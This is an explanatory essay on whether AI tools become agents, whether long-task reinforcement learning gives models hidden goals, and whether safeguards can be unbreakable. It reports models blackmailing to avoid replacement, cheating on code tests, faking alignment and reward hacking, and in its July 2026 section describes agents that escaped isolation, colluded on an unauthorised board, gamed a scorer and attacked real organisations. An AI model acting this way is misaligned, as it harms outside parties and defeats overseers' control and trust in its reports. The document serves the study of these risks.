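In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised AI safety researchers for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. In his account, both first calculate which action would best achieve some result, but a tool then reports its answer to the user, while an agent carries out the action. His main example of a tool, reproduced in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. He thought that tools should be "our default picture" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

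K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, expected advanced AI to arrive as a growing range of services, such as translation or engineering design, each with a limited task and limited resources. One service would develop new services, so nobody would need a single system that could do everything. Drexler allowed for agents that carry out bounded tasks, but he thought a general agent that modifies itself and pursues open-ended goals offered "no compelling value". He also predicted that people would hand over fast tactical decisions to AI but keep strategic ones, where they have time to weigh advice.

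Separate services can add up to an agent, which Carlsmith raises as a difficulty for this picture. A company might use one system to propose plans, another to predict how much each would earn, a third to predict whether a panel of judges would find them legal and ethical, and a fourth to divide the chosen plan into jobs for further systems. The whole arrangement pursues the company's long-term earnings, even though no single component does.

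The writer Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, that people would turn AI tools into agents. His economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose software works on a job for 50 minutes and a person then takes ten minutes to approve the result. Software that is 100 times faster cuts the job from an hour to ten and a half minutes, nearly all of it spent on approval. Letting the software act without approval would cut the job to 30 seconds. The better the tool becomes, the more its owner gains by removing the person. Gwern gives the example of chess contests in which people and programs played together as teams. The people chose most of the moves at first, but by about 2007 they were increasingly losing games through their own mistakes,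 including clicking on the wrong square.

Gwern also argued that agents would be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to look something up. An agent can always limit itself to answering questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This holds for the best possible systems if, as Gwern specifies, the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, but it doesn't show that a good agent is easier to train than a good tool.

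Others expected agency to appear whether or not anyone wanted it. Carlsmith cites Yudkowsky's suggestion that training that optimizes a system hard enough for almost anything may lead it to choose actions for their consequences. Natural selection produced people who plan, although it does not plan itself. *Tools want to become agents* gives a different reason. If someone asks a powerful tool for the best plan using all available resources, those resources include the tool itself. The best plan may therefore be to put the tool in charge, though someone would still have to adopt that plan.

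### How agency arrived

Language models at first looked much like the tools Karnofsky had described. GPT-3, trained to predict text, could translate, summarise and write simple programs, but it did nothing until somebody gave it a prompt. It could already imitate agents, because predicting what a negotiator in a story says next requires continuing the negotiator's pursuit of a goal. Gwern had thought the idea that a tool might contain dangerous planning of its own was mostly theoretical, until he saw how well GPT-3 could play such roles.

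Developers then built agents around these models. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026), a paper on automating research in cosmology, defines an agent as a language model together with the context it receives and the tools it can use. The surrounding software supplies a goal and a list of tools, and the model writes out an action. The software executes the action and adds the result to the context, and the model then writes the next one. The paper expresses this as

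*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *G*, *T*, *C*ₜ₋₁),

which means that the action at step *t* depends on the goal *G*, the tools *T* and the context *C* up to that point. A chatbot's reply depends on its context too. The important change is that an agent's context includes the effects of its own earlier actions, so it can notice that one route has failed and choose another.

Some of an agent's persistence can come from written instructions. *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (2026) describes an agent that plays DiscoveryWorld, a simulated game about scientific discovery. Its prompt instructs the model to take exactly one action per turn, predict what will follow, and change strategy if the last action failed.

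An instruction like this is useful only if the model can keep following it, and reinforcement learning can affect whether it does. Hubinger argued that rewarding results creates a pressure towards agency that text prediction lacks. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, goes further, claiming that AIs tend to become more driven as training makes them more effective, whatever their engineers want. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This shows that a model can find an unplanned way to complete a task when the planned one is blocked, but not that every effective model will come to behave this way.

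Agents now do a substantial amount of real work, including some of the research at OpenAI. The company's success rates come from a single AI laboratory, where adoption is probably unusually high, and they don't measure how often a person had to help. People choose the tasks, and there is much less evidence that agents keep their own goals from one task to the next.

### Destination and route

Gwern correctly predicted that AI development would lead to agents. His essay has changed since 2016, and its comments on GPT-3 are hindsight, but in April 2021, well before coding agents were in wide use, Carlsmith was already quoting its claim that agents are "what we and the free market *want*". *Aren't AIs just tools?* likewise says that laboratories went on to build agents because doing so made business sense and users wanted them. Carlsmith also considered usefulness his strongest reason to expect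 agents, ahead of the chance that they would emerge as a by-product.

Gwern's argument about intelligence fits less well with how today's agents were developed. They got most of their broad knowledge from predicting a fixed collection of text, which is how he expected people to train tools. Reasoning models support his argument better, since they can vary how much they compute before answering.

Karnofsky predicted the path of AI development more accurately than its outcome. Broadly capable tools did come first, and for a few years they were the normal form of advanced AI. His own description suggests why this didn't last. If a tool and an agent differ only in whether the last step reports an action or executes it, turning one into the other takes little work.

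Drexler's forecast was partly right. Today's agents mostly have bounded tasks, as he expected, and companies still develop models separately from using them. But a few general models now do work that he expected many specialised components to share. Coding agents are closer to the task agents he allowed for, so their success doesn't refute his claim about self-modifying agents with open-ended goals. A real test would be whether companies pay for agents that set their own long-term aims. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, Drexler clarified that he takes the importance of concerns about agents as "assumed, not debated".

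GPT-3 is evidence against the view that broad ability would bring strong agency from the start. It doesn't refute the weaker claim that agency would eventually appear in any system with enough training. That claim may now be impossible to test on its own, because developers added agency on purpose before anyone could find out. Most of these forecasts can't be given Brier scores because they lack dates and probabilities. Carlsmith did give a 65% chance that systems with all three of his properties would be possible and affordable before 2070, but that forecast can't be counted as a miss until then.

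The order in which capability and agency arrived also affects safety. *LLMs as a planning overhang* warns that language models that are harmless as tools could accelerate dangerous agents once those arrive, because the agents can draw on the models' planning ability. The software loop that turns a model into an agent is simple, so a new ability in a chatbot may soon be available to agents too. But researchers had several years to study broadly capable models before those models could do much by themselves. The essay considers speeding up work on agents and slowing down work on tools, so that agents arrive when there is less planning ability for them to use. That would be hard now that developers use the same models for both.

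## Whether training on long tasks gives AI systems unwanted goals

An agent that works on something for days may be pursuing exactly what its user asked for. It may also be pursuing something else that happened to earn the same score in training, and as long as the two coincide, nobody watching can tell them apart. Some alignment researchers expect training on long tasks to make the second possibility more likely. Their argument has four premises:

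1. Tasks that involve influencing the world over a long period reward gathering resources and influence.
2. Success at such tasks requires coherent pursuit of goals, so enough reinforcement learning on them will tend to produce systems that pursue goals coherently.
3. Most systems with long-term goals benefit from appearing aligned during training, because training then leaves their goals alone until release.
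4. Once a system only appears aligned, rewarding good results no longer corrects its goals, which can stay unwanted or drift further.

Hubinger sets out all four in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had already argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that systems able to do long tasks tend to have goals. He added that a system may not end up with the goal its developers trained it for. For example, natural selection favoured people who left descendants, but people evolved to like good meals and the admiration of friends, and later invented birth control.

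### Resources and influence

A business with spare cash can survive a bad month, so a model scored on a business's profit over several years would probably do better by building up reserves. Hubinger expects companies to train models on tasks like this because an AI that could run a company would be very valuable.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that are easy to confuse: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future. He argues that arguments for catastrophe depend on the third claim, but their defenders mostly give evidence for the first. As an example, he says money would help with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other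 people and the rule of law.

Training could close part of this gap. If reserves raise the score, training strengthens whatever behaviour builds them, even if the model hasn't worked out that money is useful. But it does so only as far as the score rewards that behaviour, and developers can deduct points for fraud when they detect it. The premise is therefore plausible for ordinary resource gathering but has much less support for extreme resource gathering.

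Thorstad also doubts that capable models would take a badly stated goal literally. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a system that is told to cure cancer as fast as possible and gives everyone tumours to run more trials. Thorstad put this plan to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which rejected it on moral grounds. His test shows that the model understands what is wrong with the plan, but not how a model would act after long training that rewarded fast cures. An agent could understand the objection without giving it any weight.

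Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested whether reinforcement learning makes a model reason more about power. They gave the same 76 prompts, on themes such as evading shutdown and hiding unwanted behaviour, to 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small open model. Two versions came from earlier stages of training and 14 from reinforcement learning on problems with automatically checkable answers. GPT-4o judged whether each response contained power-seeking reasoning.

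| Stage of training | Responses with power-seeking reasoning |
|---|---|
| After imitating example answers | 25.0% |
| After training on preferred answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final version | 11.8% |

Between the first row and the last, 13 prompts stopped producing such reasoning and three started. If training made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. The fall is better established than the rise before it, because a second judge agreed with GPT-4o on 88% of the final version's responses but on only 55% at step 200. However, the researchers cut responses off at 1,024 tokens. If later versions reasoned for longer, more of their responses may have been cut off before reaching a plan, which would exaggerate the fall.

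The experiment counts against the idea that any kind of reinforcement learning steadily increases power-seeking. It hardly tests the premise about long tasks, because money and influence don't help a model solve a mathematics problem.

### Success and goals

Soares uses "wanting" to describe behaviour. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, whatever was going on inside it. In this sense, a system wants an outcome if it keeps returning to it despite many different obstacles. Long tasks in an unpredictable world are full of obstacles, so Soares thinks that succeeding at them is nearly the same thing as wanting in this sense. Attempts to shut the system down would also be obstacles to the outcome it wants.

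In the comments on Soares's post, Paul Christiano objected that this doesn't establish the kind of wanting that makes AI dangerous. A system that is good at finding actions that lead to *X* may be just as good at finding ones that lead to *Y*. If it pursues whichever one the prompt names, its user can change what it wants by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk mostly assume that people can't control or test what a system wants, and Christiano thought Soares had moved from one meaning of "want" to the other.

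A defender of Soares replied by citing an earlier comment in which Soares argued that reality is too chaotic for anyone to get a complete plan from a system in advance. A biologist can't write down what to do after every possible experimental result, so somebody has to keep the reasoner running as results come in. Another participant answered that the user could ask for the next good action each time. In a six-month project, people could also rate every hour of work on whether it looked sensible, and never reward the final outcome. That would train the system to choose actions its raters approve of, rather than to make the project succeed at any cost. Nobody in the discussion knew how much performance would be lost this way.

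The same participant conceded that this reassurance would no longer hold if most of an agent's ability came from reinforcement learning rather than from imitating people or from software that engineers had designed. In 2023 that was far from the case. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, which weakens Christiano's objection, though users still set most agents' tasks with a prompt.

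A later reviewer of the post, who voted against including it in a collection of the year's best work, accepts the link between long tasks and wanting but describes three ways to avoid the problem. A system could also want to act with integrity, strongly enough to override its other goals when they conflict. Its goals could be designed so that they never make betrayal attractive in new situations. Or people could choose not to build systems that pursue long tasks on their own. Companies have largely given up the last option, but the first is what makes most ambitious people safe to work with.

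### Appearing aligned

Hubinger fears that if a model has acquired long-term goals and knows it is in training, it will behave well only because it is being trained. Its good behaviour would earn a high score, so training would leave its goals unchanged. In the same way, a driving examiner can't distinguish a learner who stays under the speed limit only because the examiner is in the car from one who always means to, however many tests they take.

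The premise that most such systems would do this concerns possible systems, but training doesn't choose among them at random. It starts from a model trained on an enormous amount of human writing, and developers can teach the model to accept correction before it becomes capable enough to plan around them. A model that already accepts correction has little reason to protect its goals. However, if long training rewards only gathering resources, a compliant model will stay compliant only if compliance is compatible with high profits, because the training rewards profits when the two conflict.

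Besides looking at results, developers can read a model's written reasoning and examine its internal activity. Hubinger puts interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, first among the research he recommends. A more capable model may get better at behaving well in tests but still think about being tested, which these methods could reveal. If developers do detect a bad goal, they still have to remove it. Training the model until the detector no longer finds the goal may remove it, or may only teach the model to hold it in a form the detector misses.

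### Hubinger's three routes

Hubinger thought training might produce misaligned systems in three ways, one of which was through long tasks. In a talk in early 2024, he estimated the probability that each would be catastrophic.

| Route | Probability, early 2024 | His view in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Text prediction alone creates a misaligned agent | 5–10% | 1–5% |
| Reinforcement learning selects a misaligned persona | 10–15% | Seen so far only in an easy version |
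| Reinforcement learning on long tasks creates a misaligned agent | 20–25% | Hardly tested, and still the most worrying |

He didn't combine the three. If they were independent, the 2024 figures would give a 32% to 43% chance that at least one was catastrophic.

A persona is a character that a model has learned to imitate from its training text, such as a helpful assistant or a scheming robot from a film. A small amount of reinforcement learning mostly makes one of these characters more prominent. Hubinger says the misaligned personas found so far have been easy to spot, because they write their bad intentions into their reasoning and fall for invented test scenarios. He expects them to become harder to spot as models become more capable. A weak model does badly when it imitates a superintelligent machine, so training favours simpler characters. A stronger model may get more reward for playing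 the superintelligent machine, and a misaligned version of that character would be much better at hiding its intentions.

He thinks long training on real-world goals would build a new agent with its own aims, whereas the persona route only brings out a character the model already knows. He considers the long-training route barely tested because developers were still doing little training of this kind when he wrote. Vending-Bench uses such a task, but only to test models.

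This makes it hard to judge his largest probability from how existing models behave. Good behaviour doesn't lower it much if the models haven't had the relevant training, and bad behaviour may come from personas instead.

### The audits of 2025

In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, recalls that the first models trained with heavy reinforcement learning gave him reason to worry early in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often cheated on tests of its code, OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception, and most of the models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being replaced. He wrote an internal memo about these problems, which he says has not held up well.

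Leike's main evidence of improvement comes from automated audits. One AI system tries to get the model being tested to misbehave in a given scenario, such as an imminent shutdown that the model can stop only by harming someone. Another system then judges the transcript. On this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude 4 models released in May, and Claude Opus 4.5 improved on it in November. OpenAI's and Google's models also improved, and GPT-5.2 scored about the same as Opus 4.5.

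The clearest result concerns agentic misalignment, in which an agent blackmails or sabotages people to protect itself or its goal. Anthropic added example responses, new reinforcement learning prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. Leike wrote that the rate of this behaviour had been "essentially 0" since Sonnet 4.5.

A model that recognises an audit might behave well only while the audit lasts. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic found and removed a set of training data that had made the model suspect it was being tested, and the resulting model was less suspicious and less misaligned. If the model had been behaving well mostly because it suspected a test, its behaviour should have got worse. Leike concludes that awareness of testing has some effect, but a minor one compared with the improvement in alignment, though he can't say whether this holds for other companies' models.

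These results are strong evidence against the view that more reinforcement learning inevitably makes models unmanageable. They are weaker evidence against Hubinger's concern that training on long tasks could give models unwanted goals, because Leike doesn't say how much of the added training involved long tasks, and Hubinger, who works at the same company, says little of it did. The two largely agree about the present situation. Leike says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can read and understand what models produce. He also notes that making a malicious version of Claude would be easy too, so a behaviour that takes little training to remove may also take little to restore.

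### Coherent and erratic failures

If long tasks require coherent pursuit of goals, failures on long tasks might be coherent too, with the system reliably heading for the wrong outcome. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same task many times and comparing the mistakes. Their method divides error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

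Suppose two kitchen scales weigh 100 grams of flour. One always shows 103 grams, and the other shows 103 half the time and 97 the other half. Both have a mean squared error of 9, but the first scale's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first scale and 1 for the second.

The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and multiple-choice questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more its errors came from variance between attempts. Harder questions take longer, so they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts varied more but were about as accurate. On an open-ended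 question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 gave a different answer almost every time.

Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to copy a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned to aim for the lowest point sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

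Hägele and colleagues infer that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like determined pursuit of the wrong goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique on LessWrong, objects that the measure does not capture how dangerous a system is. A superhuman system that almost never erred would still count as highly incoherent if its few errors varied, and a rock would count as perfectly coherent. In a reply, a member of the research team agreed that this terminology had caused confusion, suggested the more exact name "cross-sample error-consistency", and accepted that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment. *Another short critique of the Anthropic "Hot Mess" paper* argues that a hypothesis unrelated to the models could explain the same results.

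The measure has a particular problem with rare misbehaviour. If a run scores 1 when the system misbehaves and 0 when it doesn't, and *p* is the chance of misbehaving, then the average error is *p*, the squared bias is *p*², and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so error-incoherence is 1 − *p*. A system that misbehaves in 1% of runs is therefore 99% incoherent by definition, whether it misbehaved by accident or carefully carried out a plan in those runs.

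Soares and Hubinger claim that a system needs coherent goals to succeed at long tasks, but Hägele and colleagues measured what happens when systems fail. A system could fail in a different way each time and still have a coherent goal, just as a climber who reaches most summits but gets lost in a different way on each of the others is still trying to reach summits. The tasks also had clear correct answers, so there was little room for the score to differ from what people wanted. Hägele and colleagues expect that where the score is badly chosen, consistent pursuit of the wrong thing could become the main kind of failure as models improve.

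The study does give some support to the sceptics. Agents whose behaviour varies this much between attempts would struggle to keep a secret goal for months. But developers are working hard to make agents steadier on long tasks, because customers want reliable work.

### Reward hacking that spreads

Training on short tasks can also produce unwanted behaviour. In 2025 Betley and colleagues trained a model to write code with security holes and found that it began to give harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that this happened in 20% of answers to eight selected questions and 6% of answers to a set of 48 chosen in advance. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. Since the code was identical, the model had apparently picked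 up the implied character of someone who would secretly give a customer insecure code.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that bad training data from four unrelated fields all drew on one pattern of activity inside the model, and that this pattern was present before the training began. Blocking the pattern during training cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model without any bad training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. This roughly matches Hubinger's persona route, in which training brings out a character the model already had.

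In these experiments the researchers supplied the bad data on purpose. Hubinger cites a case closer to ordinary development, from a 2025 paper he wrote with Monte MacDiarmid and others. Models learned to cheat in the kind of reinforcement learning environments used for commercial models, and then became severely misaligned in other areas. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also says that recent evidence suggests reward hacking generalises widely.

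Hubinger says researchers have begun to find remedies. One is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that taking it no longer implies a dishonest character. This relies on the same effect as the security course. However, the title of *Conditional misalignment* (2026) states that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment "behind contextual triggers", so a model could pass general tests and still misbehave when something in the situation resembles its training.

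*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) says that the reason narrow training has such broad effects "remains contested", and that results from different set-ups are hard to compare. It also says that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on wrong advice tend to recommend harmful things. If each kind of bad training produces its own pattern of behaviour, a single rate of misalignment doesn't show those differences.

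Long tasks could make this problem worse even if the four-premise argument fails, because their results are harder to check. Developers are therefore more likely to reward some cheating by accident, and the cheating may then spread. If it does, training on long tasks would produce unwanted behaviour because of flawed scoring, whether or not the model has long-term goals or hides them.

### The incidents of July 2026

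In July 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted against real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. This may have happened because the agents had a lasting goal of their own, because they pursued the assigned task or its score too far, or because their developers failed to contain them. Poor containment can explain how an agent reached the outside world but not why it acted as it did there, so either of the other explanations could also be true.

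The larger incident was the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which happened while OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and about 700 took part in the attack, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The account of the agents' motives comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), for which two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI.

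The researchers found that the agents' main goal was to understand how the test's scorer worked. In a post introducing the report, Greenblatt (2026) says that within four hours the agents had a way of cheating that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the results.

The agents' behavior fits best with something Christiano wrote in his dispute with Soares. He expected that a system trained to get high reward in many settings would come to want reward, or something that usually goes with it, and that this tendency would increase with general competence more than with the length of tasks. The behavior is poor evidence for a lasting goal, because everything in that account served the score on one test. It also isn't quite excessive devotion to the assigned task, since the agents were supposed to solve security problems and instead tried to get credit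 without solving them.

The agents did keep to one aim for days, work around obstacles and recruit one another, all abilities that the long-task argument is about. A system with a worse aim could use the same abilities, so the incident makes the argument's premise about coherent pursuit more credible, but it is little evidence about hidden goals. It also shows that agents in the same test don't all behave alike. A comment below *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* quotes an agent that recognised another agent's actions as malicious and took no part. About 500 others did not join the attack, though some may never have had the chance.

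The findings about motive are limited because the investigators had six days and, noze reports, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed, so a transcript isn't always a reliable record of what an agent did or why. Another commenter criticised OpenAI's restrictive access terms. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, except in cases marked in the report. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, written by one of the investigators in a personal capacity, calls the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last.

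The second incident happened from 25 to 28 July at the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its staff ran agents on cybersecurity challenges 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the internet. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The actions failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm, according to its technical paper, which Willison quotes.

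The test conditions partly explain this. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the institute tested seven models with internet access and with the filters against cyber misuse switched off. An agent given a hacking task under those conditions can attack the wrong target without having a goal of its own. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) calls such conduct "genie behavior", a name that suggests a wish granted without regard for what the person meant.

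Still, most of the models had the same open connection and did nothing of the kind, so containment can't be the whole explanation. The 17 actions by Mythos 5 can't be turned into a failure rate without knowing the number of runs, and a single run could include several actions. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute also saw signs of "potentially deceptive behaviours". If the deception was meant to avoid correction, as the premise about appearing aligned predicts, it would matter more than the attacks. But an agent might also deceive an outsider because that helped with the challenge.

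Mythos 5 is a later model from the company whose audits had found almost no agentic misalignment. Those audits looked for agents that harm people to protect themselves or their goals, while the Mythos 5 agents were trying to finish a challenge, so the two results are compatible. Together they show that removing one kind of misbehaviour leaves others in place.

After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for investigations into whether such behaviour can be traced to particular reinforcement learning runs that rewarded it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The findings would be the most direct evidence on whether training created the unwanted goal. A simpler experiment would be to repeat the test after telling the agents that their score no longer counts. Agents that were only pursuing the score should stop targeting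 the scorer. If any carried on, their behaviour would be harder to explain without a goal of their own.

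## Whether any safeguard can be unbreakable

If training can leave an agent with goals its developers didn't intend, they need safeguards that hold even when the agent, or somebody using it, tries to get around them. People who call a safeguard unbreakable may mean any of four things:

- no attack on it exists
- attacks exist, but nobody could find one at a feasible cost
- nobody has found an attack so far
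- somebody may break it, but the break would do little harm

Anyone can attack ordinary encryption by guessing the key, but a 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer trying a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. If a manufacturer's own locksmith fails to pick a new padlock in an afternoon, that shows only that nobody has opened it yet, which is a much weaker claim. A thief can use a stolen contactless card, but the bank limits the damage by asking for a PIN after a few payments.

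People confuse these meanings in both directions. Suppose a company's testers try for a month to get past a safeguard and fail. The company announces that the safeguard is secure, and its customers conclude that no attack exists. A critic then finds an attack and concludes that the safeguard is useless, even if the attack took a team six months to find and the company can block it in a day.

### Pictures altered to fool a program

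The longest record of attempts to build a robust safeguard comes from image classifiers, programs that name what is in a picture. Adversarial examples are subtly altered pictures that fool these programs. The usual test is the CIFAR-10 test from the 2021 forecasting contest, in which the attacker may change each colour value by up to 8.

The attacker in this test knows everything about the program, including its internal numbers, and can calculate whether raising or lowering each colour value would make the right answer less likely. A typical attack moves every value by 2 in the harmful direction, recalculates, and repeats this ten times, pulling back any value that has moved more than 8 from its original. Each change has a tiny effect, but thousands of them push towards the same mistake.

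The main defence is adversarial training, which runs this kind of attack during training and teaches the program the right label for the altered picture. In symbols, the developer looks for the internal numbers θ that minimise

average over pictures of [max over permitted δ of *L*(θ, *x* + δ, *y*)],

where *x* is a picture, *y* its correct label, δ the attacker's change and *L* the penalty for a wrong answer. The attacker picks the worst change for each picture, and the developer adjusts the program to do as well as possible against it. With a ten-step attack, Bartoldson and colleagues calculate, each step of training costs about nine times as much as usual.

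### Standardised tests

A program's score on this test is its robust accuracy. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that nobody can calculate it exactly for a large network. Testers instead run attacks and count the pictures the program still classifies correctly. This gives an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower the count. Even honest researchers would therefore get a score that was too high if they tested their own defence with a weak attack.

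Some defences also made attacks harder to find without making the program much safer. If a program rounds off a picture's colour values before using them, a small change usually has no effect on its output, so the attacker can't calculate how to alter the picture. Pictures that fool the program may still exist, and an attacker can find them with another method. By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and it was often unclear which defences worked.

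Croce and colleagues responded with a public leaderboard, RobustBench. They run the same four attacks, called AutoAttack, on each program, and each attack tries only the pictures on which the earlier ones failed. One of the four doesn't use the program's internal numbers, so hiding the direction of attack doesn't stop it. Outsiders can submit stronger attacks, and the leaderboard then shows the lower score. Four published defences score below 2%, hardly better than a program with no defence, which scores zero.

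The failure to find an attack so far can be treated as stronger evidence of robustness than it is. A 2024 method called MeanSparse scored 75.28% against AutoAttack, which would have been the record, but a further attack cut the score to 73.10%. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) still gives MeanSparse's robust accuracy as 75.28% and calls it the most robust model.

A network can meet the strictest standard for some pictures. RobustBench lists a small network from 2020 with a mathematical proof that no permitted change can fool it on 32.24% of the test pictures. AutoAttack failed to fool it on 32.64%, so the true figure lies between the two. The trade-off is that the network labels only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly. Croce and colleagues don't rank networks by how many pictures such proofs cover, so other networks may have proofs that cover more.

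### The record since 2018

The table shows the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 among the programs published each year, taking each program's lowest score under any attack. The last column, from Bunzel, gives the best accuracy on untouched pictures that any program had reached by that year.

| Year | Best under attack | Same program, untouched pictures | Best of any program, untouched pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
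| 2018 | 44.0% | 87.1% | 93.6% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% | 99.4% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% | 99.5% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% | 99.5% |
| 2022 | 65.8% | 91.6% | 99.5% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% | 99.5% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% | 99.5% |

Robust accuracy rose by 22 points in the first two years and by only 8 in the next four. Bartoldson and colleagues hold the record of 73.71%, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed their network first in June 2026. Bunzel notes that the newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Progress may have stopped, or researchers may have moved on to language models and stopped submitting.

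Making a network robust also reduces its accuracy on unaltered pictures. The record-holding network mislabels 6.3% of them, about 13 times as many as the best undefended program. Some of this gap comes from differences in design. Bunzel found that all the CIFAR-10 programs on the leaderboard were on average 12 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended program, but 7.6 points less accurate than undefended networks of the same or a similar design.

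Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy on untouched pictures depends on how often attacks happen. An undefended network gets 99.5% of untouched pictures right and almost none of the attacked ones. If every mistake does equal harm, the robust network is better overall only when more than about 7% of pictures have been attacked. Most businesses face a far lower rate of attack, but an attacker would choose the mistakes that do the most harm.

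### Projections from scaling laws

Bartoldson and colleagues tested whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. They trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million internal numbers on up to 100 million computer-generated pictures, and fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts performance from size. For perfectly realistic training pictures it is

*L* = *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ + *E*,

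where *L* is the average penalty, *N* the size of the network, *D* the number of training pictures, and the other letters constants estimated from the results. As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero but *E* remains. That floor corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

They estimate that reaching human performance, also about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips. That is around a billion times the computation used for their record. The projection is uncertain because it extends so far beyond the data, and it covers only one family of networks with one kind of training. A better method could change the estimate, and they recommend looking for one.

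Part of the shortfall comes from altered pictures that no longer match their labels. Three members of the team and GPT-4 reviewed the 2,629 pictures that had fooled the best network, and the team used their answers to reject 727 as invalid. Removing those raises the network's score from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%. People are still 17 points ahead, so the invalid pictures help explain why nobody can score 100%, but not why programs do worse than people. However, the human viewers had an advantage because nobody had designed the changes to fool people.

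These results apply only partly to chatbots. An attacker in the image test has a complete copy of the program and unlimited attempts, and the program has to answer every time. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can keep the model's internal numbers private, refuse requests, close accounts and repair weaknesses. But the image attacker can make only tiny changes, while a chatbot's user can write anything, in any language or code. The image results are a good reason to doubt that any chatbot is immune to attack, but they are a much poorer guide to how difficult an attack would be, which the tests of deployed models in the next section measure more directly.

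### A proof about filters

Many chatbot safeguards are filters, separate programs that read a prompt before it reaches the model and block it if it looks dangerous. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models, no filter much faster than the model can do this reliably. The filter may learn from real data and from trying prompts on the model, but once in use, it can't see the model's internal workings. It also has to let innocent prompts through, since otherwise it could block everything.

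The proof relies on a time-lock puzzle, a problem that is quick to set but takes a fixed amount of computation to solve. The usual version starts with a number *r*, squares it *t* times, and keeps only the remainder after dividing by *n*, the product of two secret primes. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. Whoever set the puzzle can use the primes as a shortcut.

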